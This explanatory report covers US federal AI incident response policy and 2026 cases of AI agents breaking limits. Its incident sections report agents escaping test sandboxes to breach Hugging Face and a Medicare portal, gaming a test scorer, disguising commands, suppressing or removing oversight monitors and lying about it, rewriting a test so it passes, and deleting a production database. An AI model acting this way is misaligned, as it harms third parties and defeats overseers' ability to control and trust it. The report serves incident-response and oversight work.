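# Federal AI incident response and AI information sharing and analysis centers in the United States

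## Federal cyber response and what the 2025 AI Action Plan added

AI incident response means detecting, stopping and repairing the damage when someone attacks an AI system, or when the system malfunctions or acts outside the limits its operator set. The United States government is adding this work to the structures it built to handle cyberattacks. These include response teams, written playbooks, and information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), which organizations use to exchange threat information with each other and with government.

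The effort dates from July 2025, when the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of recommended policies with six items on AI incidents and AI threat information. The subject became urgent a year later. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (AI models with software and tools that let them act toward a goal on their own) broke out of a testing environment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Cyber responders have decades of practice against outside intruders, but it is uncertain how much of it applies to software that acts against the people running it.

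### What an incident response team does

An incident response team handles attacks on an organization's computers. Its members, called incident handlers, confirm that an attack has happened, collect evidence, limit the damage, find the cause and get systems running again. Some organizations keep handlers on staff, others hire a security company, and many do both. Handlers usually work with lawyers, press officers and the owners of the affected systems, and they may need senior leaders to decide whether to shut down a critical service.

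The standard American description of cyber incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST issued it in 2004, based on a 1991 guide (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). The 2012 edition, Revision 2, described a four-phase cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity.

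Suppose a payroll clerk at a hospital types her password into a forged login page. The hospital's response team has already prepared by listing the hospital's machines, storing logs and backups, and making sure everyone knows who may disconnect a server. The team detects the attack when it gets an alert that the clerk's account has logged in from a country where the hospital has no staff. It analyzes the logs and finds that the intruder has copied payroll files and installed a remote-control program on two computers. To contain the incident, the team disables the account and takes both computers off the network. The program is still on the disks and would start again if anyone plugged the machines back in, so the team eradicates it by wiping the disks and also resets every password the intruder could have seen. To recover, the team restores the files from backup, reconnects the computers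 and watches them for some weeks. Afterward, the team reviews what to change, and the hospital starts requiring a second proof of identity at login, which becomes part of its preparation for the next attack.

The phases depend on each other. Containment alone only delays the intruder, and if the analysis misses a third infected computer, the intruder can return through it after the handlers clean the other two.

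Federal law defines a cybersecurity incident broadly, as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violates security policy. But the seven examples in the current edition of the guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), all describe an attacker's actions. The hospital's response also depends on the intruder being an outsider, and it works because a computer with a clean disk works as the hospital intends. An AI agent may already have passwords from its operator, and reinstalling the same model may bring back the same behavior. The most similar case in the guide is an employee who causes an incident on purpose, when human resources may join the response.

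### What Revision 3 changed

NIST (2025) announced Revision 3 on 3 April 2025 to replace the 2012 edition. Nelson and colleagues attribute the rewrite to a change in incidents. In 2012, incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two, so it made sense to treat response as a separate, occasional job. Incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so an organization that waits until recovery ends will learn its lessons too late.

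The new edition therefore follows the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST's general scheme for managing cyber risk. Govern means setting strategy and policy, Identify means understanding the organization's risks, and Protect means putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. The old phases correspond to the functions as follows.

| Phase in Revision 2 | Functions in Revision 3 |
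|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect; Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover; Identify (Improvement) |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement) |

Improvement, the part of Identify that covers lessons learned, recurs because handlers can learn something at any point. At the hospital, they would warn every department about the forged login page on the first morning instead of waiting for the closing meeting.

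Revision 3 of SP 800-61 no longer covers how to carry out a response in detail, because NIST judged that the details change too often and differ too much between organizations for one fixed document. NIST instead points readers to online resources, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) response playbooks for examples of step-by-step procedures. Rewriting SP 800-61 for AI would therefore settle the general scheme, but much of the practical instruction would have to come from elsewhere. Revision 3 also lets organizations use whichever life cycle suits them, so the terms of the older sequence (contain, eradicate and recover) remain in use.

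### The agencies and their new names

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), helps civilian federal agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking, defend their networks. NIST, in the Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and guidelines that are generally voluntary for private companies. NIST's AI center, CAISI, tests advanced AI models for national security risks and works with industry on voluntary standards. The National Security Agency (NSA), in the Department of Defense, gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect military and classified systems. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates computer crime and collects evidence for prosecutions.

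The center that began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute has been renamed twice. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its emphasis toward American competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The Action Plan, published the next month, uses the name CAISI. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov reported that by October 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA had a Super Intelligence Security Center.

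In an executive order of 29 September 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives SI the same meaning that AI already has in federal statute, so any system that counted as AI before counts as SI, regardless of how capable it is. The order does not change statutes, and agencies need not alter earlier regulations, contracts or presidential actions.

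Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a separate legal definition of super intelligence (SI) and assess whether it should replace the existing definition of AI, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* notes. If Congress adopted a different definition, the scope of any legal duty that depends on the term could change. For now the problem is mostly practical, since anyone searching federal documents for guidance on AI incidents has to look under both names. Press accounts of the same NIST consortium use both "AI Consortium" and "SI Consortium".

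### The Action Plan's instructions and their status

*America's AI Action Plan* lists the six items on two consecutive pages, three under critical infrastructure cybersecurity and three under AI incident response. All six are recommended policy actions, with no deadlines or budgets. The passage on incident response does not define an AI incident; the concern stated there is the effect on critical services "if systems fail".

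**The AI-ISAC.** DHS is to establish an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, in collaboration with NIST's AI center and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy. The center's purpose is to spread information and intelligence about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors. ISACs normally serve a single sector, and Cybersecurity Dive reported in July 2025 that this one would be the first without such a tie. *Status in December 2026: launch unconfirmed.*

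**Guidance on AI vulnerabilities.** DHS is also to issue and maintain guidance for companies on fixing and responding to vulnerabilities and threats specific to AI. Data poisoning is one such threat: an attacker tampers with the data from which a model learns. In an adversarial example attack, someone crafts an input that makes a finished model err. CISA (2026) released joint guidance on 1 May 2026 about the careful adoption of agentic AI services, meaning services built on AI agents. The NSA and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were its partners, and the NSA stressed rigorous monitoring and human oversight in its own release. This is useful advice for an organization deciding how to bring agents in. The White House had asked for help with remediation and response, which come later. *Status: partly done.*

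**Standards and team equipment.** Under the plan, NIST, including its AI center, is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that response standards, best practices and the technical capabilities of response teams account for AI. The plan's example of such a capability is the fly-away kit, portable equipment that responders carry to an incident.

NIST began with a workshop of more than 400 participants in May 2026, which it presented as a step toward carrying out the plan. It proposed two lines of work, one on cyberattacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction that could harm national security and public safety. The split follows from existing definitions of an incident, which fit a malfunction with no attacker less easily than an attack. Nelson told participants that an attack on an AI system meets the working definition NIST shares with CISA's playbook.

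In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take uninstructed actions during training and evaluation. NIST counts them as progress on the Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov. In November, NIST's report on the workshop set out a plan to update the main guide, SP 800-61. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* summarizes the plan. It is unconfirmed whether response teams have AI equipment. This item has the most visible work behind it of the six, but the October practices don't cover agents that go wrong in a customer's network.

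The White House's AI Action Plan also calls for adding considerations for AI systems to CISA's Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks, the step-by-step procedures that federal agencies use as a model for their own. The revised playbooks would also require an agency's chief information security officer to consult its chief AI officer, its senior privacy official, NIST's AI center and others as appropriate. The plan names no lead for the revision, but the playbooks belong to CISA, and CyberScoop described the change in July 2025 as CISA's task. Whether the playbooks have been revised is unconfirmed. The council of federal security chiefs has formed a related working group on AI security governance, which acting federal security chief Michael Duffy announced on 14 October, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*.

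Consultation can help because a security chief who disconnects an AI system may not know which services depend on it, while the chief AI officer probably does. But consultation takes time, and participants at NIST's workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may move faster than human responders, according to MeriTalk. The plan leaves open the important question of whether a revised playbook would let the security chief disconnect a system first and consult afterwards.

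**Sharing AI vulnerability information.** Two items deal with this. Federal agencies are to pass known AI vulnerabilities to the private sector, where appropriate, through existing channels for software flaws; the plan names no lead agency. The Defense Department, DHS and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence are to encourage responsible sharing as they carry out Executive Order 14306, a cybersecurity order of June 2025. *Status: a channel exists for flaws that AI finds; one for flaws in AI systems is unconfirmed.*

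The White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws discovered by AI models, on 14 July 2026. Trump had required it in an executive order the month before, according to CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department (the "Department of War" in newer documents) manage it. Gold Eagle collects reports of these flaws, checks them and removes duplicates. Confirmed flaws then go out through VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA uses to disclose vulnerabilities, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. If an AI model finds a flaw in a hospital's database software, the report belongs in Gold Eagle. A trick that makes the hospital's own AI model leak patient records is a different kind of flaw, closer to what the Action Plan's sharing items describe. Gold Eagle shows that the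 government can set up a clearinghouse quickly, but it does not replace the AI-ISAC.

Incident reporting has moved to a White House task force of advisers on AI. On 12 November its vice chair, Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, CNA reported. The members also discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Ten days earlier, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had been absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller that the group could have trouble dealing with infrastructure operators without the agency. Those operators are the intended users of the AI-ISAC, which the Action Plan assigns to CISA's parent department.

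## The 2026 incidents: what AI agents did and when governments were told

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents breaking the limits set by the organization that runs them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when the agents escaped onto the internet. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were behind it until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. Most of the known dates come from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

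### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI ran its tests in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with no direct access to the internet. The agents could download software components from a shared internal server. In May, some agents received tasks they could not complete because they lacked access to the necessary files. They began leaving each other requests on the shared server, and on 26 May they used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time, but testing continued.

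The first security alert followed on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to turn software flaws into working attacks. They also saw that agents were using the shared server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic took the server down. While restoring it the next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' passwords and access keys, and had a rebuilt server running within about six hours. OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server and set up a new message board.

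On 5 July, OpenAI cut off access, closed the entry point and restored the system, which is the usual response to an intruder. These steps failed because OpenAI then launched more agents on the same kind of task. Some ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board was open. The model may have picked up the habit there, and restoring the server would not have removed it.

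Independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the company's servers from 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. He argued that catching this in May could have prevented the July attack. Researchers who reviewed his evidence saw no sign that the May probing had led to a breach, and OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

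### The attack and its discovery

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, 11 July, using flaws in the company's own software and credentials that users had accidentally exposed. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one part of the system to having administrator access on several clusters of machines. By 13 July they had also copied four private code repositories.

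Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through its own monitoring, from a pattern in security alerts that it sorts with an AI model. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". By the time of publication, the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, begun replacing credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was.

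Hugging Face reconstructed the attack by using AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, finishing in hours what would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on its own machines. It now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

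OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about activity on OpenAI's own network, which agents in a new round of tests were attacking. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By then, agents had taken control of an underlying server and read 956 stored secrets.

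On 20 July, OpenAI's responders called Hugging Face after finding Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved in an outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. Its own investigation had found the same storage account, along with the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI said that day that its agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public statement of 21 July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the attack on OpenAI's network on 19 July, but the alert came eight days after the intrusion at Hugging Face began and three days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI might have taken longer to connect the two incidents if Hugging Face had not disclosed the intrusion or had investigated it less carefully.

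Containment took longer than the first announcement suggested. On 20 July OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and blocked the test from restarting. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI halted training and use of the research model. On 29 July, six days after staff reported the shutdown complete, OpenAI found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too.

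### The August reports and their limits

On 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its technical report, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research released a joint study of the agents' behavior. Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher had spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

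OpenAI and the reviewers differ on the purpose of the attack. In July, OpenAI said the agents were looking for test solutions in Hugging Face's database. The reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored their test worked. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to trick the scorer into passing them. The difference matters to responders trying to predict an agent's next target, because if the reviewers are right, securing the solutions would not have removed the reason for the attack.

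In about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated, agents had disguised commands they ran. The falsifications the reviewers saw were small, but a responder cannot treat an agent's own record as complete.

The evidence about the response itself is weaker. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, so the study ends a week before OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were out of scope, and the reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI could also redact the reviewers' text, although they wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers. The account of who noticed what inside the company, and when, therefore comes largely from OpenAI.

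### What federal agencies did

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July but did not name the agencies. According to sources in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), the FBI knew about the intrusion well before OpenAI noticed it. The FBI declined to comment for Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

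An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but named no agency and gave no date, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. One person familiar with the matter said contact began once OpenAI learned of the breach. OpenAI's public statement, last updated on 26 August, describes its notices to Hugging Face and other service owners but does not mention notifying any government.

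There is no public record of what the FBI, CISA or any other federal agency did with this information in July, though they may well have acted without announcing it. The first documented step in Washington came on 31 July, when Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter posted by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and stop the agents in real time. They also raised the problem of safety filters that block defenders. The voluntary practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA followed in October.

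An official preparing for the next incident can study the two companies' actions almost hour by hour, but has no comparably detailed account of the government's actions.

### The Medicare portal and other cases

The Australian government has published far more about its own response to an OpenAI agent. In November it released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age used them to build a timeline, in Australian Eastern time, for its article *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

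Early on 19 June an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The company's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past training and test runs, but waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

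The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff read it the next afternoon, about 35 hours after it arrived. Services Australia reported the incident to the national cyber security center on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

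The email notice came 83 days after the breach. Press reports usually say 84 because they combine the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email. For 29 of those 83 days, the breach was already on record. OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

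Hugging Face was notified much faster than Services Australia, on the same day that OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. But Hugging Face was already investigating, and OpenAI needed its help to establish the link. Services Australia had not noticed anything, so it did not know to ask.

The dates of the remaining cases are less certain. Several come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security vendor Mitiga. Those dates are tentative until a company's own disclosure confirms them.

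Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A TechRadar contributor writes that the models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. The TechRadar article also lists a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police and a breach of three companies by Google's Gemini. It includes Meta among the developers that disclosed cases between July and October but gives no date for Meta's.

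The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, conducted 122 test runs with safeguards deliberately turned off. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs.

A dash in the table below means the date is unconfirmed. Only the Australian row has all its dates, and TechRadar is the only source for the Google and Philadelphia rows.

| Case | Event | Discovery by operator | Notice to affected party or government | Publication | Delay |
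|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, Australia (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 83 days from event to notice; 97 to publication |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | – | – | 30 July | Three to four months from the earliest event to publication |
| Three companies (Google) | May | – | – | About September | About four months from event to confirmation |
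| Meta's case | – | – | – | July to October | Unknown |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | About 28 September | – | – | 72 days from event to discovery |
| 122 test runs (UK AI Security Institute) | – | – | – | – | Unknown |

The missing notice dates make it hard to judge how quickly developers warn the people affected. Publication dates cannot replace them, because a company may have privately told the affected organization weeks before publishing.

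Evidence can also be lost during long delays. TechRadar's contributor points out that many organizations delete their logs after 90 days. Services Australia read OpenAI's email on day 84, so on a 90-day schedule it would have had six days left to save the logs of the breach.

### What the cases can show about response

Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) interviewed former officials and security experts, who largely rejected the idea that agents had made the government's existing security practices obsolete. The agents mostly used the same techniques as human intruders. They looked for exposed systems, stole credentials and moved from one connected system to the next. The experts thought the agents differed in speed and scale.

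This fits what happened at Hugging Face. The company found the intrusion, closed the flaws, rebuilt its machines and replaced credentials, much as the hospital in the payroll example would. OpenAI took similar steps on 5 July, and they failed. Existing methods may therefore suit the victim of an agent better than its operator, though one incident is weak evidence for that. The victim can shut the agent out, while the operator has to decide whether to stop running it. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided not to stop it, even though the main signs were available to them. OpenAI has since begun writing rules on which behaviors require escalation and who may halt the affected activity.

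The cases also show that neither AI developers nor the organizations their agents breach can be relied on to notice a breach. Hugging Face caught its intruder within days, but Services Australia did not catch its own, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. OpenAI took 54 days to put the Medicare breach on record. In Australia, a response plan that begins with an alert would not have started until the email arrived.

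A federal agency could be affected by such an incident or could operate the agent that caused it. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, told Nextgov/FCW that a similar federal incident could begin with authorized security testing if an agent strayed from the system it was supposed to test. In that case the agency, as the operator, might have to warn someone else.

These accounts can't establish an incident rate for AI agents in ordinary use because the public count of incidents is incomplete. TechRadar's contributor found roughly 30 disclosed accounts from four developers but estimated the true number at more than 80. About half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them. In another episode, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board. Fortune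 (2026) reported that OpenAI had apparently decided not to disclose this, although researchers saw signs that employees had learned of it and shut the agents down.

Calculating a rate also requires the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. Information Age reports that OpenAI's review covered billions of training and test runs, but these varied widely in task, model and access. Dividing a few dozen incidents by billions of runs would produce a meaningless number, because it would treat a run with no internet access the same as one that could reach a government website.

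In the UK institute's test, agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of the runs. The safeguards were off, so this rate cannot be applied to a customer's network. The Hugging Face agents also ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. That may be right, but the independent reviewers did not check it.

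Ordinary use could be safer than these tests because it has more safeguards, or more dangerous where nobody monitors the agents as closely as a developer can. The Medicare case is a reason not to dismiss the second possibility. Although that agent also lacked the usual safeguards, it was looking up public spending on health care, the kind of research many organizations would give an agent.

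## Deciding whether an event is a cyber incident, a control incident or neither

Whoever learns of an event like the Medicare breach has to decide what kind of incident it is, and the label can affect who hears about it. OpenAI at first classified its agents' use of the German wiki as misalignment, meaning a model was not doing what its developers wanted, rather than as a security incident. In Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, a security vendor says this classification is why the episode stayed unknown until researchers published their findings.

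Federal agencies now have two main incident definitions. Congress wrote the older one, which covers cybersecurity incidents. The newer one, which covers control incidents, comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued on 16 October 2026.

### The two definitions

Under the U.S. Code (2020), an event is an incident if it meets either of two tests. It meets what might be called the harm test if it actually or imminently endangers, "without lawful authority", the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. It meets the policy test if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. Congress wrote this definition for the security of federal information, but NIST also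 uses it in its general incident response guide. The Department of Homeland Security repeats both tests in a contracting rule, *3004.470-2 Definitions*.

In a control incident, one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody, whether the operator or an attacker, instructed them to take. Those actions must compromise an explicit or implicit policy, control or security measure that the operator imposed to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. The event need not affect anyone outside the organization. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

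CISA aimed the practices particularly at agents that are not yet deployed and have reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The definition also includes incidents during ordinary use, so a hospital could apply it to an agent it bought.

### Source and target

NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the event, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. An event that starts with an AI agent and endangers a computer can be both.

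Suppose a hospital uses an agent to schedule appointments. If an intruder breaks into the agent's server and copies patient names, the hospital has a cybersecurity incident. If the agent emails the names to an outside laboratory without instruction, the hospital has both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident, because the agent is the source and the patient data are the target. If the agent telephones a supplier and cancels a delivery without instruction, the hospital may have only a control incident. The agencies' examples outside cybersecurity include moving physical equipment, contacting outside parties and making financial transactions, all without authorization.

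The definition CISA used for an earlier exercise on AI incidents would not have covered the canceled delivery. As SecurityWeek quoted it, an incident had to endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, of other systems it enabled or created, or of information stored on any of them. It also had to disrupt the AI system's behavior enough to require intervention. This definition was close to the statute's harm test, applied to AI systems.

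### What the policy test already reaches

The distinction between source and target suits the harm test better than the policy test. Under the policy test, breaking a security policy is enough, even if no system is damaged and no data is exposed. The statute does not specify that a person has to break the policy, so some AI agent behavior may already count as a cybersecurity incident.

Two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October show how this could work. In one, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), a researcher asked an agent to collect employee feedback from a Slack channel without posting there. The agent had a subagent suppress alerts from a system that monitors for misbehavior, so the system kept recording but no human received its warnings. In the other case, an agent copying part of a software system removed the monitor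 and replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked about the monitor, the agent denied removing it.

*Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that OpenAI listed no outside parties affected. The agents were also using access OpenAI had given them, and no exposed data was reported, so the harm test is difficult to apply. Both cases look like control incidents because the agents weakened human oversight without being told to. If OpenAI's monitoring requirement is part of its security policy, both cases also meet the policy test.

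An organization can widen or narrow the policy test by changing what its policies cover. A rule that employees must not disable monitoring may not clearly apply to an agent, while a rule for "any user or automated system" would. A violation would be harder to show if nobody had written the limit down, which is one reason the newer definition is useful. The policy test also has no threshold for significance, whereas a control incident requires significant actions. Under the policy test, an agent that opens one forbidden web page could fall into the same legal category as a thief who copies a database.

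### Why prompt injection counts as instructed

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. A backdoored model is one that someone has deliberately altered to misbehave when it meets a certain trigger. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, because they define "uninstructed" as directed by neither the operator nor "any adversarial source". The lawyers writing in the National Law Review ask whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

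How responders fix the problem depends on its cause. After a prompt injection, they can look for the attacker's message, block its source and check which other agents read it. If the agent acted without being instructed to, there is no message to find, and similar agents may do the same thing on their next task. The agencies leave some room for mixed cases because they exclude attacker-directed actions only as the "primary cause" of a control incident. If an attacker tells an agent to copy one file and the agent also switches off its own logging unprompted, switching off the logging might still qualify as a control incident.

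The main objection is that responders cannot tell the causes apart when they need to. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarizes an article by an expert at BeyondTrust, an identity security company that sponsored the article's publication. The expert argues that an agent's intent is usually unknown when an incident happens. Investigators have only an identity, its permissions and a log of its actions, so the expert says they should first ask whose credentials the agent used.

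BeyondTrust sells products that help answer that question, but participants at NIST's workshop in May described a similar problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injections and unauthorized agent actions. Investigators may also struggle to reproduce an incident, because an AI system can give different outputs under similar conditions.

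The definition partly answers the objection because it depends on instruction, not intent. OpenAI has admitted that it cannot satisfactorily explain why its agents disabled the monitors, but it does not need an explanation to classify the cases. Showing that nobody instructed an agent is still difficult. Investigators have to examine what the agent read before it acted, possibly thousands of pages and messages, and rule out a backdoor in the model.

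A TechRadar contributor calls the exclusion a blind spot for companies that use agents, because these attacks fall outside the new category. The attacks are still cybersecurity incidents, so existing response procedures apply, though NIST has not yet adapted its main guide to agents. The contributor also points out that the victim of an agent's intrusion should report it as an intrusion, whatever caused it.

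Responders can classify an event in two stages, because its effects are usually visible before its cause. They can open a suspected cybersecurity incident at once and decide later whether it is a control incident. Until then, the operator has to consider both an outside attacker and an AI agent as possible causes. If it wrongly assumes an outside attacker, other agents may continue doing the same thing while staff search for an intruder.

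Reporting forms may add to the confusion. CISA's revised form, released in November 2026, covers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. The form describes activity using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of attacker behavior. An agent acting on its own might use hacking techniques, or resemble an insider because it works with access its operator gave it, but reporting either would not show that the agent acted without human direction.

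### Five events classified

The table applies the two definitions to five simplified events. The agencies mention some of these situations but have not ruled on these exact cases.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals a model's weights | Yes | No |
| A prompt injection makes an agent delete files | Yes | No |
| A test agent enters a third party's network uninstructed | Yes | Yes |
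| An agent makes an unauthorized payment | Depends on the access it used and the policies it broke | Yes, if significant |
| A safeguard blocks an agent's attempt to break a limit | Possibly, if the threat was imminent | Usually a near-miss |

Anyone who steals a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model. The theft is a cyber incident because the thief has taken confidential information without authority, which meets the harm test. It is not a control incident because no agent took an uninstructed action. If an agent copied the weights to an outside server without being instructed to, the event would be both kinds of incident. The agencies advise operators to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could do this.

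**A prompt injection that deletes files.** An agent sorting a company's support email opens a message with a hidden instruction to delete a customer folder, and deletes it. This is a cybersecurity incident because the files are no longer available and the attacker had no authority to remove them. Although the agent broke a limit, the definition of a control incident does not apply because an attacker directed the agent.

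PocketOS, a company that makes software for automotive businesses, suffered a similar loss in May with no reported injection. An agent encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database and its backups, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. That permission makes it less clear that the agent lacked "lawful authority". The event could still be a control incident, because permission to delete files does not imply permission to destroy the company's records, and exceeding an implicit limit is enough. In either case, staff would first notice missing data.

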